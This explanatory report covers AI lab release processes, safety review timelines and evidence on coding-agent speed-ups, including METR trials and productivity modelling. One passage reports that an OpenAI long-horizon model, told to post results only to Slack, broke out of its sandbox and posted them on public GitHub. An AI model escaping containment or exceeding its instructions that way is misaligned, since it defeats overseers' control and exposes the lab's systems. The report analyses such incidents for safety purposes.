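# Faster Product Development at AI Labs and Its Effect on Safety Review

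## How AI labs build, review and release products

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, directly to software developers or through products such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the best known. Before a new model or product reaches customers, lab staff check whether it works and is safe enough, and someone with the authority decides whether to release it. These checks and the release decision make up the safety review.

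Labs now write much of their software with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision. The labs say that work that once took months now takes weeks or less. Safety review does not automatically speed up with the coding. The resulting pressure on the review depends on what it involves, which differs considerably between the two kinds of things a lab can release.

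AI labs release two kinds of product, models and features. A model release puts new weights into use. Weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds to any input. A feature leaves the weights unchanged. It might be an app, a coding tool, a link to a user's email, or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything). An engineer with a coding agent may finish a feature in a day, whereas a new model needs long training runs on thousands of specialised chips, so evidence that features are arriving faster doesn't show that models are too.

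### The path of a new model

During training, engineers save working copies of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, so testing can start before training ends. Anthropic's staff test several snapshots and then judge the risk from the release candidate and from the trend that led up to it, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusing a question about pathogens, for example, would hide what the model knows. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 on biology generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Testers who use such snapshots examine something slightly different from what customers get, and readers have to trust Anthropic's judgment that the snapshot was representative.

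A lab's staff start using a model well before the public does, in a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in sealed environments. Once employees use it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI therefore first tests the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing.

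The review before a model's internal use can be brief. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model's apparent strength worried staff enough to arrange a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. It was the first time the company had done this. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the system card on 7 April.

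Internal use also tests a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and that behaved, in limited staff use, in ways the existing tests had not caught. When told to post some results only to Slack, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on the public code site GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole work sessions and restored limited access. OpenAI cites this as a reason to release models gradually and learn from their use. That is fair, but OpenAI's own systems were exposed to the behaviour before its testers knew to look for it.

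Capability tests measure the most a model can do, and drawing out that performance is called elicitation. Some of these tests run automatically, such as two long virology tasks on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. Other tests need people, who take time to recruit and brief. For one exercise, Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with specialists in language models, gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and had independent experts grade the plans. Uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it, are slow for the same reason.

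Outside organisations do part of the safety testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company has shared with them, including early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, the model's written reasoning. In November 2026 the company began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on site, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. External testing is not always finished before a model is widely used inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked companies about the order. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company replied that certain external tests had preceded broad internal deployment, and another that external testing had finished only afterwards.

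Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave or to break its safeguards. OpenAI distinguishes it from expert probing, in which specialists use a model on realistic tasks and rate how much it helps. Anthropic uses "expert red teaming" for something very close to expert probing. Its biology experts scored Mythos 5.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median score was 2. So when a lab says it "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell from the term alone what the testers did or for how long.

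The safeguards, which include filters that screen requests and answers and rules about who gets access, need their own tests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the system pass certain risky questions on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates coverage, meaning which harmful requests the safeguards address, from robustness against people who try to get round them. Testers cannot finish this part until the safeguards are nearly final, so it falls late in the process, close to the launch date.

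The lab then gathers the results in a system card, its report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that adoption of such documents is uneven across the industry.

A lab approves releases under its safety framework, a written policy that links test results to required safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an example from September 2026, when the company concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so release required stronger safeguards. OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases, which are structured,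 evidence-based arguments that a given use is acceptably safe, though *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group can examine decisions, and a committee of the nonprofit foundation's board oversees them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's nonprofit obligations. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but said its safety framework had not required this.

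Labs often release products in steps. In a staged release, a lab starts with small groups and widens access as evidence comes in. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work. A research preview is an early public version that the lab labels as unfinished and releases to learn from. Even an ordinary launch may have separate announcement and release dates. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as "rolling out soon" on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*).

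### The shorter path of a feature

Suppose a team wants its chatbot to read users' calendars. It can add this feature without training a model. An engineer has a coding agent draft the software, another engineer or an automated reviewer checks the code, and the team runs software tests. Colleagues try the feature for a few days. The team then switches it on for a small share of users, watches for complaints and errors, and widens access.

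Labs publish much less about how they release features on existing models than about how they release new models, so outsiders have to infer which checks features skip from where the formal checks apply. Anthropic issues a system card with each model release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for Californian and European law, is also organized around models. A feature on an existing model would normally be released without new weapons-related capability tests, uplift trials, another round of outside model testing or its own system card. This is reasonable because the weights have not changed, so most of what testers learned about the model's knowledge still holds.

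A model's behaviour can change with its system prompt. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its model tests, that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views 41.4% of the time with no added instructions and 60.2% of the time on the company's own site, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness. That prompt raised the rate, but a careless one could presumably lower it, and a system prompt takes only minutes to edit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with. For example, a model that has only ever answered questions poses different risks once it can send email.

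Larger features get their own reviews. OpenAI's dots are always-on agents that each have a computer and work across a user's apps. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes secure sign-ins, user-set rules and a separate check before the agent acts. Such reviews mostly cover permissions, privacy and security. Not every model goes through the full review process. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess chemical and biological risk in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model less capable than its most advanced ones, and omitted the work with human experts.

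### Four lengths of time

A lab that has become "faster" may have shortened any of four things.

| Quantity | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Build time | the lab decides to make a product or feature | a version is ready to ship |
| Release interval | the lab releases a model to the public | the same lab releases its next one |
| Testing period | evaluators get access to a model | the lab decides on its use or release |
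| Time in internal use | staff or internal systems start using a model | the public release |

Development time, release interval, internal use and testing period can change independently. If three teams each need 90 days to produce a model and finish 30 days apart, the public gets a new model every month without any team working faster. A short release interval can therefore coexist with a long testing period, provided that the work overlaps. Long internal use does not guarantee long testing, because staff might use a model for six weeks while an outside evaluator gets access only in the last week. The testing period for a single model may also differ between testers, since internal teams, contractors and government institutes rarely start on the same day.

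### How review becomes the bottleneck

In a hypothetical example, a lab takes 180 days to build a feature and then 14 days to review it, so review is about 7% of the 194-day cycle. If coding agents cut the build time to 7 days and review still takes 14, the cycle falls to 21 days and review is about 67% of it.

Building has become about 26 times faster, but the whole cycle is only about 9 times faster. Further gains in coding will not help much. If build time is *B*, review time is *R*, and building speeds up by a factor *k*, the cycle speeds up by (*B* + *R*) / (*B*/*k* + *R*). However large *k* becomes, this speedup cannot exceed 1 + *B*/*R*, which is just under 14 here. This is an instance of Amdahl's law in computer science, by which the part of a job that has not sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

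The shorter schedule makes the review the obvious thing to cut, even if nobody at the company cares less about safety than before. Halving the review would have saved a manager 7 days out of 194 under the old schedule, hardly enough to justify an argument with the safety team, but it saves 7 days out of 21 under the new one.

Faster development is harder for reviewers to keep up with when many teams share one panel. Suppose ten teams each start a new feature as soon as they hand over the last one, and a single panel reviews the features one at a time, taking 14 days for each. If each build takes 180 days, a feature arrives every 18 days on average, and the panel keeps up. If each build takes 7 days, twenty features arrive during each review. To keep pace, the lab would need twenty panels or would have to finish each review in about 17 hours.

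Real reviews are less rigid than this. Part of those 14 days may be spent waiting for a meeting, and testers can start on an early version while engineers finish the product, as they do with model checkpoints. AI can also do some of the reviewing. Most features don't need two weeks of scrutiny, so a lab can sort them and send only the risky ones to the panel. How well this works depends largely on who does the sorting and how quickly.

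## What the labs say about their own speed

Much of the evidence that build times have fallen comes from the people who build the products. The most specific claims come from Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Cowork, a related agent for office work. In an episode of Lenny's Podcast dated 23 April 2026, she said that many features that would once have taken her team six months now took a month, and occasionally a week or a day, according to the transcript in StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* (2026). The episode's opening clip omits the week, and StationLM's summary mentions only the drop from six months to one day.

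In July 2026, Wu told the programmer Simon Willison that the time between having an idea and building it had fallen from between six and twelve months to perhaps a week (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). That figure covers only the time to build a feature, while her April figure seems to run until users have it and so would include any review before release.

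Neither figure compares one team's measured times before and after. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so by April 2026 the public had used it for only fourteen months, hardly long enough for the team to have a record of six-month features to compare with. In July, Wu described how product managers in general had worked two years earlier. She said they would typically talk to customers, spend six months getting other departments to agree, and write a thorough specification before anyone wrote code. By that account, most of the time saved was planning time. Coding agents still account for part of the saving, because a long specification guards against putting a lot of work into building the wrong thing, and building now takes much less work.

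Wu also qualified the claim. In April she said that some projects, especially those needing a lot of infrastructure (the shared systems products run on), still took many months, and that the team still wrote full requirements documents for them. In July she added that infrastructure work still required getting all the details right.

### Working methods behind the claim

Wu's team usually builds a working prototype instead of writing a specification. When a feature is unusually ambiguous, the team may write a single page on its goals, its best uses and the failures that need fixing. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Yan describes a similar habit on another Anthropic team. She manages a service for running agents in the cloud, and with Claude Code she can build a trial agent on an unfinished version of it in an afternoon. After such trials, her team redesigned parts of the service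 several times to fix problems that she thinks a document review lasting several weeks would have missed.

Design has changed in the same direction. In *The design process is dead. Here's what's replacing it* (2026), Jenny Wen, head of design for Claude, estimated that mock-ups and prototypes took up 60 to 70% of design work a few years ago, and that mock-ups now take up 30 to 40%.

Anthropic's engineers give Claude Code more freedom on features at the product's edges than on core logic, according to the company's guide to how its teams use the tool. At the edges, they let the agent write and test code in a loop, then take over when the result is about 80% complete. They supervise its work on core logic in real time and give it detailed instructions. The guide's example of a successful edge feature is Vim mode, a set of keyboard commands, for which Claude wrote roughly 70% of the final code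 on its own.

Fewer people have to agree before a team releases a feature. Wu's team reviews its business figures together every week and keeps a written list of principles, including who its main users are, so engineers can make decisions without waiting for a product manager. She said some engineers can read a complaint on Twitter and ship a product in response by the end of the week with almost no help from a product manager.

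Anthropic's employees and some early customers try features first, and the team keeps changing a feature until people like it. Before public release, a feature has to meet the company's internal minimums for active users and retention (how many people keep using it). Wu thinks this requirement improves quality because people abandon unpolished features. But it measures whether colleagues find a feature useful, so a feature could pass easily and still leak data or be simple to abuse. Employees trying out a tool for their own work have little reason to attack it.

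The team then ships almost everything as a research preview and warns users that Anthropic may not support the feature forever. According to Wu, this reduces the commitment involved in a launch, so the team can release something in a week or two. Comparing that time directly with release times under the older approach exaggerates the gain in speed, because the older approach was to release a more or less finished feature. The team now releases an early version, and some of the work that once came before release comes after it.

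Wu acknowledged that Anthropic now sometimes has overlapping features and that users struggle to keep up. She said that launching something with bugs would once have kept her awake, but she now accepts it because users report the problems quickly and the team fixes them in the next release. That policy is sensible for faults that users notice and engineers can reverse, but it offers less protection against harm that a later release can't undo, such as the exposure of private files.

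The final steps before launch are quick too. After colleagues have tried a feature, its engineers post it in a standing "launch room" when they think it is ready. Staff from documentation, marketing and developer relations can then have the announcement ready the next day. Wu did not mention a safety or security reviewer when describing this process.

But some features do get such a review. In auto mode, a second model checks the actions Claude Code is about to take, so the user no longer has to approve them one by one. Anthropic's staff got it in January 2026 and the public got it on 24 March, seven to twelve weeks later. Wu told Willison that her team had worked with the company's alignment and safeguards staff to build tests and strengthen the feature before release. Anthropic has also hired outside red-teamers to attack it. The one-day and one-week timelines probably belong to features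 whose failure would do much less harm.

The podcast's host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked Wu whether her team was fast because of Mythos Preview, a model available to Anthropic's staff but not to most customers. She said the model had sped up shipping a little, but the team had already been fast for several quarters. She mostly credited process and the team's expectations of itself, and said she wanted to remove "every single barrier to shipping things".

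Her answer concerned one new model, so coding agents may still be important more generally. Earlier in the interview, she named faster engineering and rapidly improving models as reasons for the shorter timelines. But if she is right about process, much of the speed-up comes from management decisions to consult fewer people, write less down and release earlier. These decisions can directly affect safety review, even where coding is no faster.

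### Sora, Cowork and Bun

In *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*, OpenAI engineers Hum and Marsan (2025) describe building the Android version of Sora, an app that turned written prompts into videos. Four engineers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took it from prototype to worldwide launch between 8 October and 5 November 2025. Employees had a version after 18 days. The team estimates that Codex wrote 85% of the project.

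The engineers had a lot to start from. Sora already ran on iPhones, so they could have Codex translate the existing app and server logic into Android's programming language. They also had a small internal prototype. They designed the app's structure themselves, built the login and basic networking, and wrote a few complete features for Codex to imitate. In an early attempt, they had Codex build the whole app from the iPhone code in one go, and the result technically worked but was unreliable and unsatisfying to use.

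Hum and Marsan compare their 28 days with the months that many engineers would generally be expected to need, not with the time a comparable project took. They found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to making decisions, giving feedback and fitting the changes together. The 10 days between the staff version and the launch made up more than a third of the schedule. Their account covers crash rates, software tests and code review, but doesn't mention a safety review of the app. Perhaps the team had little new to examine, because iPhone users already had the video model.

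Cowork apparently took even less time. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) in January that his team had built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. VentureBeat reported that Felix Rieseberg, who also worked on Cowork, confirmed the figure on a livestream. Cherny wrote on X that Claude Code had built "all" of the product, according to Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026).

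The team had built prototypes and explored ideas before the sprint, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*. Cowork also shares its underlying architecture with Claude Code. The week and a half therefore covers the last stretch of development, when the team turned an existing agent into something that people who don't program could use. It also counts calendar days, so it doesn't show how many people worked on the product or for how many hours.

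Cherny's most extreme example is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Fortune (2026) reported in June his claim that the developer Jared Sumner had moved Bun from one programming language to another in six days. Sumner used the model Claude Opus 4.8 and a feature that runs many agents in parallel. Cherny estimated that a human team would need roughly a year. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Sumner had taken about a year to write the original by hand, which gives the estimate some basis.

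Rewriting existing software suits agents unusually well. Shihipar told Willison that an existing codebase serves as its own specification, sometimes the only complete one, and that rewriting makes sense if there is a good test suite. Agents can keep trying until the new program passes the tests the old one passed. A team inventing a product has no old version to copy and has to decide what the tests should check.

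All three are successes that the companies or their staff chose to talk about. Companies have little reason to write blog posts about projects that took the usual six months, and features that fail Anthropic's internal bar never ship, so nobody counts the time spent on them. Judging Wu's claim would require a list of everything her team started in a given period, with start and release dates. The list would show what share of features took one day, and whether those were substantial products or small additions to a menu.

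The comparisons are also uncertain, because nobody built the same thing without agents. Anthropic reports, for instance, that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But the company says this work would not otherwise have happened, so it is better evidence of additional work than of planned products being finished sooner.

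Even so, four engineers released a working app to the public in 28 days, and it reached first place in Google's app store on launch day. The cases show that a team can now build a sizeable product in weeks if it has a clear model to copy and experienced people in charge. It is much harder to tell how often a lab's ordinary projects meet those conditions.

### Counting Claude's code

Company-wide figures avoid the problem of hand-picked projects, but most count code, and in different ways. In autumn 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code within the company (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated from outside the company that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared codebase.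 The share came closer to 90% only if it included any code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts.

In January 2026 Cherny said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). He had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had cited 90%, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines also came from software rather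 than a person.

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had reported the 90% figure in October, based on the original filing. If "contributions" means merged production code, Claude's share has probably grown since May. If it means the broader category that Amodei and others had used, the figure is about the same as the one they gave a year earlier.

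Anthropic also measures code per engineer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. 金融界, citing the amended filing, reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times the 2024 daily average in the third quarter.

The choice of baseline year doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. Anthropic gives the baseline for its 8-fold figure as 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another, and others who repeat the figure give 2021–2024. But the company also reports that lines of code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives roughly the same starting level. If the two figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, after taking more than a year to rise eightfold.

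Some of that jump may be real. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Wu called it a step change because it could build many features from a single request. Around the start of the third quarter, the company launched Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack and can fix reported bugs without waiting to be assigned each one. Wu said in July that an internal version was already landing 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests. Agents that start their own tasks can produce code at a rate that isn't limited by how fast a person types instructions.

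A broader count could explain the rest. The 8-fold figure covers merged code, while "contributed" code might also include experiments, scripts or automatically generated files. The two figures may also use different kinds of average. A few engineers running hundreds of agents would raise the mean a lot but barely change the typical engineer's output.

If an engineer still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024 and total output had grown 45-fold, handwritten code would be about 2% of the total. Claude's reported share of "over 90%" is compatible with that, but it also allows for a lot of other machine-made code that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude. The reported increase most likely reflects both real growth and a wider definition. Without figures for both quarters under the same definition, the 45 should not be treated as continuing a trend that began with the 8.

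Neither multiple measures how long a feature takes to build. A team can merge far more code while each feature takes as long as before, because the team works on more features, rewrites old ones or writes longer programs. Anthropic itself calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes that coding is only part of research.

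Anthropic also polled 130 employees in its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. The question concerned projects they would have been working on anyway, so the estimate is closer to a measure of build time than a count of lines of code is. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because people may overestimate how much the tools help them.

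The labs have a commercial interest in all of these numbers because Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents their employees describe. Hum and Marsan end their account by asking what readers will make with a "team of Codex" of their own. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* carries a notice that the host may be an investor in the companies discussed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, cites the 80% and 8-fold figures as evidence of Claude Code's strength.

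Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors would hope to see a result like the 45-fold rise in code per engineer under such a plan. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the number, since companies can be sued over false statements in an S-1, but it still has some freedom to choose the accurate counting method that gives the largest result.

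## Independent measurements of the speed-up

Comparisons like Cherny's and Wu's depend on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. In a randomised trial, researchers can measure that time directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has run two such trials of coding tools (METR, 2026). The first ran from February to June 2025, when the tools were far weaker than they are now.

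### Two trials with open-source developers

The first trial involved 16 experienced developers of open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse). The developers picked their own tasks and described each one in advance. METR then randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Without random assignment, developers would use AI where they expected it to help, and a comparison of times would confuse the effect of AI with differences between the tasks.

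Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Kwa notes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of roughly 40 percentage points. The slowdown no longer describes today's agents, but the developers' error is still a reason to be wary of any estimate based on how fast people feel they are working.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone support only the claim that the earlier slowdown had probably gone.

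METR itself calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%, but the saving across all ten is 35%.

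The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and then had trouble reporting how long the original task had taken.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, though the trial can't show how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), put the time saving at 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. These gains are small compared with the labs' claims, but developers were most likely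 to hold back the tasks with the largest gains.

The refusals are also evidence of a speed-up, but limited evidence. They show that developers had come to value AI highly, but the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI, distinguishing speed from value, which are often confused in such surveys. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful work a person gets done. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. That is a large gain in speed, but it adds little value if the project didn't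 need a dashboard.

The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. For value, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial found a slowdown around that time, though it studied different people. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 slowdown result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

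The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

The same problem may affect Anthropic's March 2026 poll, in which the median answer was about 4 times. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of everything they do now, including tasks they would never have started without AI, and so overestimate the gain.

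METR's most detailed criticism is of another Anthropic survey, which may have erred in the opposite direction. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of the 16 employees it surveyed. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

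METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest answer on the employee survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The survey also stated that its purpose was to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards low answers.

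Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

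METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any sign of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also pointed out that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction.

This survey was part of a safety review. Most of the automated tests were no longer informative, so the company relied instead on a quick questionnaire to colleagues, who knew what a high answer would imply. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

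### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the 8-fold rise in merged code per engineer that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa then asked how much more research gets done as a result.

Kwa's simplest answer uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. Here the inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments:

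output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

The exponent *β* is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with code. If the amount of code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, *σ*, is 1. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. It might instead be low, as with left and right shoes in Kwa's comparison, so that more code is almost useless without more thinking. Or it might be high, as with butter and margarine, so that a researcher can make up for less thinking by running more code.

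Surprisingly, the answer hardly changes with *σ*:

| Elasticity *σ* | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding, with AI | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The amount of code a researcher produces is their coding speed multiplied by the time they spend coding. If code and other work are useful only in fixed proportion to each other, researchers who code faster will spend the time they save on other work. Their coding time falls from 50% to 17%, about a third of what it was, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce 8 times as much code. Extra code is worth little in this case, but the researchers gain a lot of time for other work.

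If coding and researchers' other work are close substitutes, researchers move almost all their time into coding, and a speed-up of 4.8 times is enough to explain the 8-fold rise in code. Extra code is then worth more, but AI saves less time in writing it. In both cases these two effects nearly cancel, and the gain stays close to 2.8.

They cancel so neatly partly by luck. When *σ* moves away from 1, the logarithm of the gain changes at a rate of about *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*], where *M* is the multiple of code. The expression in square brackets is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to the spring figure of 8. Anthropic's autumn figure of 45 is far from it, and the same model then gives a gain of 3.7 if *σ* is 0.5 and 12.2 if *σ* is 2. The method therefore works well for the spring figure, but we can learn very little from it about the autumn one.

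A line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code in which mistakes are serious, and when Kwa allows for this, the gain drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and with AI they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, measured in 2024 lines, and the square root of that is about 2.1.

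Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones. This is a good argument as long as people still read the code. Kwa concedes that researchers moving very fast may stop reading it, and that the code could then become more bloated.

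Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that such code must have some value, since people choose to spend time on it. Most people work less than 25 times as fast on these jobs, so the same amount of work should produce results worth at least 4% as much as the core code they would otherwise write by hand. But Kwa also says that code worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code could be enough to bring the gain below a factor of 2, so a minimum of 4% does not rule the problem out. The argument also assumes that people spend their time sensibly, and Kwa admits that they may write code with agents because it is fun.

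Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks that these problems together could invalidate the estimate. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's engineers are producing only about 2.5 times as much real code, the square root of which is about 1.6. Rush also questioned which group of people the figure describes. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average could change because people started or stopped coding. Rush finds a doubling per researcher plausible, but doesn't think a single metric is enough to support it.

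Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Rush's discounts are modest, but they are guesses and they multiply together, so any figure from 1.6 to 2.8 seems defensible. The true gain could also be higher, because AI helps with more than code. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

A gain of 2.8 times per researcher speeds up research by less than 2.8 times, because researchers need specialised chips to run experiments and writing the code sooner doesn't give them more chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, a gain of 2.83 times per researcher makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and Rush's figure of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast. For research to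 go twice as fast, each researcher would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

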